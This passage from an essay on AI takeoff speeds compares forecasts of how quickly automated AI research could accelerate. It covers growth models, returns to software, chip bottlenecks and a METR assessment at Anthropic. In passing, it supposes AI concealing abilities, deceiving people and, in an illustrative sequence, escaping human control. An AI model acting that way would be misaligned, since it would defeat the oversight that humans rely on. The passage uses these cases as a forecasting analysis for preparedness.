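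Events since 2018 support Christiano on economic usefulness, since AI was earning money and writing code well before it could run a research project. The concealment example is harder to answer this way, because it concerns what an AI chooses to do with an ability that improves smoothly.

### Smooth progress that fails the test

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance. In a later reply to the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised this to 40 or 50 percent, but almost all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary of his test. He gave less than a 10 percent chance to the kind of abrupt jump that Yudkowsky's side expects.

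A simple model explains how he could become both less confident of passing the test and less worried about jumps. Suppose AI and people can replace each other perfectly, so world output is the sum of what each produces. Human output stays at 100 units a year, and AI output grows by the same factor every year.

| Yearly multiple of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of the whole economy over the previous four years |
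|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200 units | 185 percent |
| 3 | 100 units | 98 percent |
| 4 | 50 units | 50 percent |
| 10 | 12.5 units | 12 percent |

Takeoff counts as slow only if the figure in the last column is at least 100 percent. AI output grows equally smoothly in every row, but takeoff is clearly slow only in the top one. At threefold growth, takeoff would also count as slow if human output rose slightly. At tenfold growth, roughly the rate at which AI companies' revenue was growing in early 2026, the economy as a whole would show very little change until a year before it doubled. The industry may not sustain that pace, but a smooth takeoff can still surprise anyone who watches only world output.

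The model probably exaggerates the surprise, because AI and people usually produce more together than separately. If AI can do tasks that take an hour while people handle projects that take a month, it raises output well before it can replace anyone. Christiano gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that this difference in task length alone would make takeoff unambiguously slow. A commenter thought such effects were small enough to ignore.

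### Why change might take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI will transform the world slowly in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025. Despite calling AI "normal", they put it on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so they expect transformative AI in the sense used here, but they expect the transformation to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that they expect the effects to be slow even if AI's abilities keep advancing quickly.

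Their reason is that an advance in the laboratory has to pass through several stages before it changes the economy. Narayanan illustrated these stages with software in *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation to the World Bank. A company trains a language model, someone builds a code editor around it, and individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Finally, the industry might reorganise so that each team has software made specially for it, instead of sharing one product with millions of others. In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that this last stage takes decades and had not really started even in software engineering.

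Electricity is his main precedent. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, with belts and gears carrying the power to every machine. Owners first tried replacing the steam boiler with an electric generator, but this didn't work well. The gains came after they realised they could deliver power wherever they needed it, and rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently, and countries needed new labour laws. All this took about 40 years.

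Some delays come from needing data that nobody can collect in a laboratory. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan said that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. For example, an AI that books travel can't make and learn from thousands of booking mistakes in an afternoon. Cotra asked whether better AI might instead apply what it learns in fields where data is easy to collect. Other delays are physical or legal. A new medical treatment can need 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of patients, however quickly a computer designs it.

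Unreliability is another obstacle. Narayanan's team compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70 percent accuracy always succeeds at the same 70 percent of its tasks, a company can assign it those tasks. But the agent might instead fail unpredictably at any task 30 percent of the time, and then the company has to check all of its work.

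In a 2025 essay published by Epoch AI, the author used a different argument to reach a similar timescale, with a median estimate of about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work. Remote jobs worldwide pay very roughly $20 trillion a year. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its past average rate, but industries that grow so fast usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s and, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since. The author also expected AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced, and estimated that the world would need about two decades to afford that many chips.

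The Epoch essay's author expects slow change at first, then explosive growth once AI has automated much of the economy and can help produce more chips, data and factories. On that view, crunch time comes later, and the long period before it gives people more time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect the transformation itself to stay gradual for as far ahead as they think anyone can usefully plan.

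### Where slow adoption stops helping

Most of this evidence concerns the economy as a whole, but AI companies adopt AI much faster than hospitals or law firms do. Anthropic's rapid handover of research work in 2026 is an example. If the danger builds up in AI research, a 40-year delay in reorganising factories offers little protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer by separating capability from power. *AGI is not a milestone* defines capability as what an AI can do and power as its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people let it control. A model that could run an electrical grid has no power over one until somebody connects it. They think companies have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and that regulation can add to those reasons where necessary. This argument is stronger for products than for a company's internal use of AI, where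 the losses of control in 2026 began.

Narayanan said in the keynote that the two men's account holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better successors to itself, breaks the pattern. They have written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if a company achieves this, and they want early-warning systems for it. Even then, they would expect obstacles outside the laboratory to keep AI from becoming superintelligent or changing the economy quickly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

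Their team has since tested AI on open-ended research. It gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars for computing, and six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. Two papers make a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had done the work. The test still suggests that success on tasks with automatic scores doesn't carry over easily to research where nobody can define success in advance.

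### A thousandfold disagreement about growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy vary far more than most forecasts. In the October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin described the range of views among thoughtful people who have studied the question. At the low end, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth, so the output of a country growing at 2 percent would double in about 30 years instead of 35. At the high end, the economy at its peak grows by 1,000 percent a year or more, doubling at least every three and a half months.

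Cotra traced the disagreement to two historical records. People who expect little change point to the last 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew by about 2 percent a year. Electricity, radio, television, computers and the internet all spread during that time without noticeably raising the growth rate. Mainstream economists often say that new technology has kept growth at 2 percent when it would otherwise have fallen. AI could be the next technology to do this.

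The other side looks back about 10,000 years. Growth in 3000 BC may have been only 0.1 percent a year, so 2 percent is extremely fast by comparison. One explanation for the acceleration is that more people had more ideas, which improved food production and so supported more people. If AI and robots could do everything needed to make more AI and robots, a similar loop could run without waiting for children to grow up. Sceptics reply that the ancient figures are too uncertain to rely on, but both sides accept that the Industrial Revolution raised growth from well below 1 percent to about 2 percent.

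Each side also has an explanation of why the other is wrong. Those who expect slow change say that people have always predicted the latest invention would transform growth, and that a convincing story about robots building robots is the kind of story such people would tell. Those who expect fast change say their critics assume that some bottleneck will always appear. A particular bottleneck may be a good reason to doubt 1,000 percent growth but not a reason to think growth will stop at 2 percent, or even 10.

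The modern record is good evidence about inventions that left some of the work to people, as every invention in it did, but much weaker evidence about a technology that could do all of the work. The longer record shows that growth rates can change, but it contains very few accelerations, and all of them depended on human minds. Which record is the better guide therefore depends largely on whether AI can replace people throughout the loop. Gradual progress wouldn't settle that question, because even growth of 1,000 percent a year could build up smoothly.

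Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Cotra described a panel whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven of the about ten people on the panel expected AGI by 2030, but eight also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked about this, some of them switched to a much weaker definition of AGI.

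Expectations about how fast AI will change society differ so much that people with similar goals can disagree about whether to speed it up or slow it down. Cotra said that many who want to speed AI up expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35. She said that many who want to slow it down expect it to overturn society within a few years at most, and would like to stretch that to about ten. Wiblin suggested that some people in the two groups might want the transition to take the same length of time.

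Near-term observations may not bring the two sides together. At the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, people from both sides spent two days looking for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. In their follow-up essay for Asterisk, they agreed that AI would behave much like a normal technology until it could do virtually everything top humans can, and that the normal-technology view would have failed if such AI were in use within a decade. They disagree about what happens between those points, where most definitions place crunch time.

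### Whether the start is only a convention

If AI gets a little better every week, no particular week separates ordinary times from crunch time, and any starting date is a convention. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument in *AGI is not a milestone*. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because the explosion of a bomb was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They think the arrival of AGI will be hard to recognize and its effects will not be immediate, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give governments nothing to act on. They also reject the idea that AI development has a critical point after which people could no longer stay in control.

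A made-up sequence helps to test how much follows from smoothness. Suppose AI improves in equal steps, and each step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The first takes 12 months, the second 8.4 and the third 5.9. The eighth takes one month and the twelfth about a week. However many steps there are, together they never take longer than

12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months.

Each step in this sequence is the same size, but the first two take more than 20 months, and all the others fit into the 20 months after that. If a parliament starts work on a bill when the third step ends, in month 26, and takes 18 months to pass it, the bill will pass in month 44, after the sequence has ended.

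The sequence partly supports the view that the start is a convention. At the beginning of any step, the time left is 3.3 times the length of that step, so every step looks the same when time is measured in steps. The steps differ only in relation to something that doesn't speed up. A treaty that takes 30 months has to begin by month 10, before AI has finished its first step. The 18-month bill has to begin by month 22, and a one-month software repair can wait until month 39, when AI has completed ten steps. Each task therefore has a last useful starting date that depends on its lead time, even though the AI curve has no boundary of its own.

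We can know that such a date exists without knowing when it falls. If the second step took 9.6 months instead of 8.4, and each later step took 0.8 times as long as the one before, the limit would be 60 months instead of 40. An error of five or six weeks in measuring one early step would move the end by 20 months. If every step took as long as the first, there would be no limit, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

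Real steps also could not keep shrinking forever. If every step needed at least a month for a training run, the sequence would be unchanged for 37 months and then continue at one step a month. It would no longer end at month 40, but this would hardly help the parliament, because about 18 more steps would occur while it passed its next bill.

Gradual progress makes some warning likely. If AI's ability to deceive people improves gradually, clumsy attempts that researchers can study should come before skilful ones. But even clear warnings don't guarantee a response. Yudkowsky doubted that weaker AI would alarm governments into acting well, pointing out that they had not scrambled to build more vaccine factories during the Covid pandemic once rich countries had most of their doses. Warnings also leave less time to react as the steps get shorter. Someone who sees a dangerous ability one step ahead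 has more than eight months at the end of the first step, but only three weeks at the end of the eighth.

Different dangers would also arrive at different points on the curve. Suppose, again only for illustration, that AI makes serious cyberattacks easy after two steps, helps amateurs build biological weapons after three, and could escape human control after eight. Those abilities would arrive in about months 20, 26 and 38. An 18-month preparation programme would have to start by month 2 for the cyberattacks, month 8 for the biological weapons and month 20 for the loss of control. A government that set a single start of crunch time at month 12, and waited until then to prepare, would be too late to finish preparing for the cyberattacks or the biological weapons before they became possible.

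## Why models of automated AI research give months or years

In the made-up sequence of shrinking steps, each step took 0.7 times as long as the one before. Changing that ratio to 0.8 moved the end of the window by 20 months. Models of automated AI research are attempts to estimate this kind of ratio from evidence, and they all contain the same feedback loop. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, on the chips it already has, and those researchers improve the software further. But researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each further gain takes more work. The window may last months if AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, because progress then speeds up. If ability grows more slowly than difficulty, progress slows down and the window may last years, even though AI does all the research.

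### The growth equation

One equation covers both outcomes:

dA/dt = g · A · (A/A₀)^φ

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of computation, and dA/dt is how fast A is improving at time t. A₀ is the value of A when AI takes over all the research, and g is the growth rate at that moment, including the initial speed-up from AI doing the research. The exponent φ (phi) combines the effects of the loop and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. As software improves, the growth rate rises if φ is positive, stays the same if φ is zero, and falls if φ is negative.

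The time T in which software becomes G times as efficient as it was at full automation is

T = (1 − G^(−φ)) / (φ · g),

or ln G / g when φ is zero. Suppose that people were making software three times as efficient each year, and that full automation makes progress five times as fast. Then g is 5 × ln 3, or about 5.5 per year. A 100,000-fold gain takes the following times:

| φ | Whole 100,000-fold gain | First tenfold gain | Last tenfold gain |
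|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 months | 3.6 months | 1 week |
| 0.1 | 15 months | 4.5 months | 1.8 months |
| 0 | 25 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| −0.1 | 47 months | 5.7 months | 14 months |

The first tenfold gain takes roughly four to six months in every row. A company that had measured only the time to that gain, with some error, would have trouble telling whether the window would last 7 months or 47.

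The starting growth rate, g, also matters, because doubling it halves all the times in the table. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect estimates of recent software progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to tenfold. With the tenfold figure, the 25 months become 12. At the original growth rate, the 25 months would become 63 if full automation made progress only twice as fast instead of five times as fast.

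### Returns to software

Much of the literature uses a different number, the "returns to software", written r. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research labour ever spent on it doubles. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a report from the research group Forethought, build r from three quantities. The first, α, is the weight of labour in research, as opposed to computing power for experiments. The second, λ, measures how well researchers work in parallel, and is below 1 because they partly duplicate each other's work. The third, β, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Writing p for the product λα,

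r = p/β and φ = p − β = p(1 − 1/r).

So φ is positive exactly when r is greater than 1. Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which give an r of 1.2 and a φ of 0.05. Each time software doubles, the extra AI labour makes research 23 percent faster, but new ideas also become harder to find, which offsets almost all of that gain and leaves progress 3.5 percent faster. At that rate, software would have to double 20 times, about a millionfold improvement, before the pace of progress doubled.

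Davidson and Houlden reached their median for r in several steps, starting from Epoch AI's finding that the efficiency of training computer-vision systems doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. They doubled this to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable AI. They then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. They lowered it to 3 because the supply of chips would no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get easy gains from trying algorithms on ever larger hardware. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because returns will probably get worse before full automation arrives.

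Each adjustment involves considerable judgment, and progress would stop accelerating if the result were only a sixth lower. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r. With p at 0.3, this means a φ between −0.45 and 0.22. In the worked example, the 100,000-fold gain would take about 70 years at the low end of that range and nine months at the high end. Uncertainty about r alone can therefore change a model's estimate from months to years.

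The report builds on *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Eth and Davidson (2025) used similar evidence to argue that the loop could overcome diminishing returns without additional chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that automation alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, although I. J. Good had assumed one would follow. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

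### The loop before full automation

Estimates of r describe a company where AI has already taken over the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop could keep accelerating with today's mixture of people and AI. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. In their data, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the index by about 15 points. They also assumed that research effort and software efficiency had both been roughly tripling each year. Under these assumptions, progress accelerates on its own only if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

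Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies didn't clearly show that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think was very likely too high. Even if the estimate was right, each point raised productivity by only about 9 percent.

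But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be growing. In a companion note, METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

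### From returns to a length

Davidson and Houlden's estimate begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. With their median values, having 30 times as many researchers would make software progress 2.8 times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast would multiply that by 5.5, for an overall speed-up of about 15 times. Surveys of AI researchers suggested speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made many of the easy improvements.

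Their model also needs a limit, because when φ is positive, the equation has software become infinitely good in a finite time. In the worked example with φ = 0.3, this happens after a little more than seven months. They estimated the limit by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, and they assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10²⁸ operations. AI training could therefore become roughly 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain.

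The brain is probably far from the best possible learner too. It has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, which is very little by the standards of language-model training. Davidson and Houlden put the total room for improvement at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude and call this a massive remaining uncertainty. In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. In the median case, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, so acceleration is mild and fairly brief.

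They ran the model many times with different values. It gave about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace would happen within one year, and about a 40 percent chance that it would happen within four months. For at least ten years of progress, the chances were about 20 percent within one year and about 10 percent within four months. They assumed that software had produced half of recent progress and that the number of chips stayed fixed, so three years of overall progress required six years of software progress. They also assumed that nobody paused to understand the new systems or check that they were safe.

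To account for training time, Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which the company used some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs, halving their length each time the pace of software progress doubled. The chances hardly changed. This assumes that a company can keep shortening training without losing much of the benefit of its discoveries.

### Forecasts that start from milestones

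The *AI 2027* forecasters based their estimate on how long each step would take humans alone. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) put a 15 percent chance on the first superhuman coder also being a Superhuman AI Researcher, or very close to one. Otherwise, they expected humans alone to need about four years to get from one to the other. The missing skills might require new training exercises, much more computation per exercise, or a scientific advance such as AI that learns from less data.

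They estimated that a superhuman coder would make software progress 5 times as fast, and a Superhuman AI Researcher 25 times as fast. Assuming the speed rises gradually from 5 to 25 times, their median estimate for getting from the first to the second was about four months. Four other forecasters at the firm FutureSearch estimated about six and a half months.

The later steps were larger, but progress through them was much faster. People alone would need another 19 years to build an AI far better than the best human researcher, and 95 more to reach superintelligence. By the end, progress would be 2,000 times as fast as without AI. The median for the whole takeoff was about a year, the length the scenario popularized.

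That median was very uncertain. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. For the last step alone, estimates of how long humans would need without AI ranged from 2.4 years to a million years. Even at 2,000 times human speed, a million years of work would take 500 years.

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, used another measure in early 2025. His median estimate was five to six orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in the year after full automation. People who made algorithms three times as efficient each year would need 10 to 13 years to make that much progress. He expected progress to run about 20 times as fast as before for a few months or years. He gave a one-in-four chance to a pessimistic case in which full automation would barely speed up progress, most likely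 because the AI researchers would be waiting for experiments to finish.

The forecasters who worked on *AI 2027* became less confident of a very fast takeoff when they built a more detailed model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that the main change was a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which they based on how fast AI had moved through the range of human skill on other tasks.

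In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, the same ratio as in the made-up sequence. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long if only taste improves. In the simple growth equation, this ratio equals 2^(1/r − 1), so a ratio of 0.7 corresponds to an r of about 2, and a ratio of 1.2 to an r of about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 gives a ratio of 0.89. The conversion is rough because the new model treats coding, taste and computing power separately.

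Doublings still got faster in 38 percent of the new model's simulations. In the rest, growth in computing power partly made up for the weaker loop. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26 percent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43 percent chance within three years. His own forecasts were higher, at 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy.

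The August 2026 revision added the time it takes to train the leading model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Davidson and Houlden had found that retraining made almost no difference, so the effect of this delay depends on how a takeoff model represents it. Results from a new test of research taste favored faster takeoffs, and Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves.

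*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder at November 2027, Halstead's at January 2029 and Lifland's at January 2030. According to a reader's comment on the update, Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was less than two and a half years away, which would be at most about 15 months after his median for the Automated Coder. The gap between these medians can differ from his median for the time between the two milestones.

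The model can also be simplified, at least for the period before full automation. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa described in METR's *Notes* a version with only eight parameters, which predicted that AI would automate 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032. This forecast covers when a period like Cotra's might begin, but not how long it would last.

### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Start mark | End mark | Length |
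|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Full automation of AI research | None | Acceleration possible; no length given |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | 30 AI systems at 30 times human speed for each researcher | 3 years of AI progress at the recent pace | About 60% within 1 year; 40% within 4 months |
| Same | Same | 10 years of AI progress | About 20% within 1 year; 10% within 4 months |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Median about 1 year; 80% range from 3 months to over 70 years |
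| Greenblatt, 2025 | Full automation of AI research | 5 to 6 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress | 1 year (median amount of progress) |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 26% within 1 year; 43% within 3 (Lifland's settings) |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | At most about 15 months between Kokotajlo's medians |
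| Kwa, 2026 | None | 99% automation of AI research | Date only, about 2032 |

Davidson and Houlden's estimates help put several rows on the same scale. They treat a superhuman coder as roughly equivalent to their model's starting point and estimate that superintelligence is about ten years of ordinary progress beyond it. By that estimate, *AI 2027* fits ten years of progress into 13 months. Davidson and Houlden's model gives only about a 20 percent chance of a faster takeoff than that. The December 2025 model gives a similar chance, 26 percent, of reaching superintelligence within a year, but it starts from the Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone.

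Greenblatt's figure is harder to compare because it counts only algorithmic progress. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, as Davidson and Houlden assume, five to six orders of magnitude equal five to six years of progress. In their model, at least three years of progress in one year is more likely than not, and ten years is unlikely, so Greenblatt's median is faster than theirs but well within their range.

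When measured between the same milestones, these forecasts disagree less than their headline lengths suggest. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters read and borrow from one another. Davidson and Houlden used Greenblatt's estimates to work out how many years of progress separate the milestones in *AI 2027*, so an error in those estimates would shift the whole comparison.

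Forecasters outside this group seem more sceptical, though they answered a different question. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025 on whether effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8 percent. Those answers combine doubts about the loop with doubts that automation would come so soon.

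### Whether a shortage of chips stops the loop

The main objection to a window of a few months is that all the copies of an AI researcher have to run their experiments on the same stock of chips, even though a company can make the copies in minutes. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder makes writing code about a hundred times as fast but software progress only five times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

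Economists express the problem as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If labour L and experimental computing power E have equal weight, and both start at 1, research effort R is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L times E. Suppose automation multiplies labour by 900 while the number of chips stays the same:

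| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 240 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers could at most double the research effort. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1 and call this assumption important.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity by fitting two versions of this kind of formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. One unresolved question is whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do. If they do, a company that triples its stock of chips may still be able to run only as many useful experiments as before.

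A shortage of chips would also weaken the loop over time. If extra AI labour eventually stopped helping, α would fall to zero and φ would become −β, which is −0.25 at Davidson and Houlden's median. In the worked example, the 100,000-fold gain would then take about 12 years, even though progress began at five times the old speed.

Eth and Davidson take this bottleneck and the months it takes to train a new model seriously, but think there are ways around both. In the LessWrong summary of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they note that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If an experiment needs half as many chips as it did last year, the same data centre can run twice as many. This works well for experiments of a fixed size, but less well if researchers must always test ideas on models close in size to the largest current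 one.

Past progress partly answers that worry. Davidson and Houlden point out that companies have had more chips every year, but the largest training runs have grown too, so the number of near-frontier experiments companies could run hasn't risen. Software kept improving anyway. But during those years researchers could also try ideas on larger amounts of hardware than anyone had used before, and they would lose that source of easy gains if the stock of chips stopped growing.

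Researchers' estimates suggest that computing power matters less than the objection implies. Those interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that with a tenth of the computing power they would make progress 40 percent more slowly. From this and a few other assumptions, the forecasters calculated that automation would make software progress 21 times as fast. But the researchers were judging a tenfold change in computing power, and a 900-fold increase in labour is much further from anyone's experience. AI might run out of useful small experiments long before labour had grown that much.

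Automated researchers could also choose projects that need more thought and fewer chips, which is one reason Lifland expects a somewhat faster takeoff than his model predicts. Better research taste would help too, because a company that avoids bad experiments gets more from the same data centre. These replies make it unlikely that research would stay at its old speed after full automation, but they don't show that it would keep accelerating.

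Cunningham and colleagues describe how acceleration could begin and then die out. Suppose running a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process a thousand times cheaper would cut the total cost by only about half. Similarly, a part of the software that already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can improve at most twofold. A company could therefore see a few months of very fast progress on the easy parts, followed by a long wait for the rest.

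The computing power available for training the final model may also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that recent algorithms bring much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If that is always true, better algorithms will eventually stop helping until a company has more chips. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they were looking for them. Companies expected to have far more chips every year, so they had little reason to search for methods that worked best with a fixed number.

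If AI improves mainly at AI research, as in Cotra's narrow case, some milestones used to mark the end of crunch time could still be far away, even with a fast feedback loop. A Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive a few months after the Automated Coder, while top-expert-dominating AI could take years. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, but add that a narrow system might discover a learning method that quickly makes progress broad again.

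### Chips, money and factories

Most of these estimates hold the number of chips fixed. Researchers at Forethought distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion by how much of AI's production AI improves. In a software intelligence explosion, it improves only the algorithms and data. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, it also expands production, including chip factories and the machines that equip them. Software can improve within hours of a discovery, but a new chip has to be manufactured, and a new factory takes even longer. Explosions that involve hardware therefore start more slowly, but they can continue after software improvements run out.

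In the worked example, a growing supply of chips would shorten slow takeoffs much more than fast ones. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, tripling the computing power for experiments makes research about 1.4 times as fast. If that computing power tripled every year, the 47-month window at φ = −0.1 would shrink to 30 months and the 25-month window at φ = 0 to 19 months, while the 7-month window would shrink by less than a month. New chips can therefore keep a takeoff with a weak software loop from lasting many years.

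Revenue can create another feedback loop. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops roughly add up, and progress accelerates on its own if the total exceeds 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.6 would die out alone, but economic loops that added 0.5 would bring the total to 1.1, and progress would keep accelerating. The revenue loop can work inside one company long before AI visibly affects national output, because the company's rising revenue can pay for its next data centre.

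The forecasters at the AI Futures Project adjust for these loops manually. Halstead thinks automated chip research and production would make takeoffs longer than five years quite unlikely. He therefore caps the time from an Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulations, and leaves it uncapped in the rest. He also sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, because real research may contain delays that a mathematical model leaves out. Until recently, for example, their model left out the time it takes to train a new AI.

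Physical production also depends on people outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A company whose software loop had stalled would need more data centres to restart it.

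## What measurements in 2026 show, and whether the window has opened

Models of automated research depend on how much AI already speeds up the work, and until late 2026 their developers mostly had to guess this from outside the companies. A team from METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to measure it, and published its assessment on 5 November. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for superhuman AI research into 2027. Other readers of the same figures doubted that AI had caused most of the speed-up.

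### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's size at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay them but gave them free use of its models. They saw scores for unreleased models but, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), neither requested nor received access to those models.

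Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if someone can say in advance what counts as success. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them.

Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval for that estimate covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about the spread of task difficulty, the estimate changed considerably, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Adding other developers' models also lowered the estimate. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated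 its models' capabilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart for LessWrong and found that a different account also fits well. In it, Anthropic's Mythos model was a one-off jump, and progress after it was faster than before, but by less than METR's main figure.

| Method | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
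|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's jump plus a new slope | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could show a single step at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The best evidence comes from later internal models, which make a lasting change more plausible but which an outsider counting product launches would have missed.

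METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

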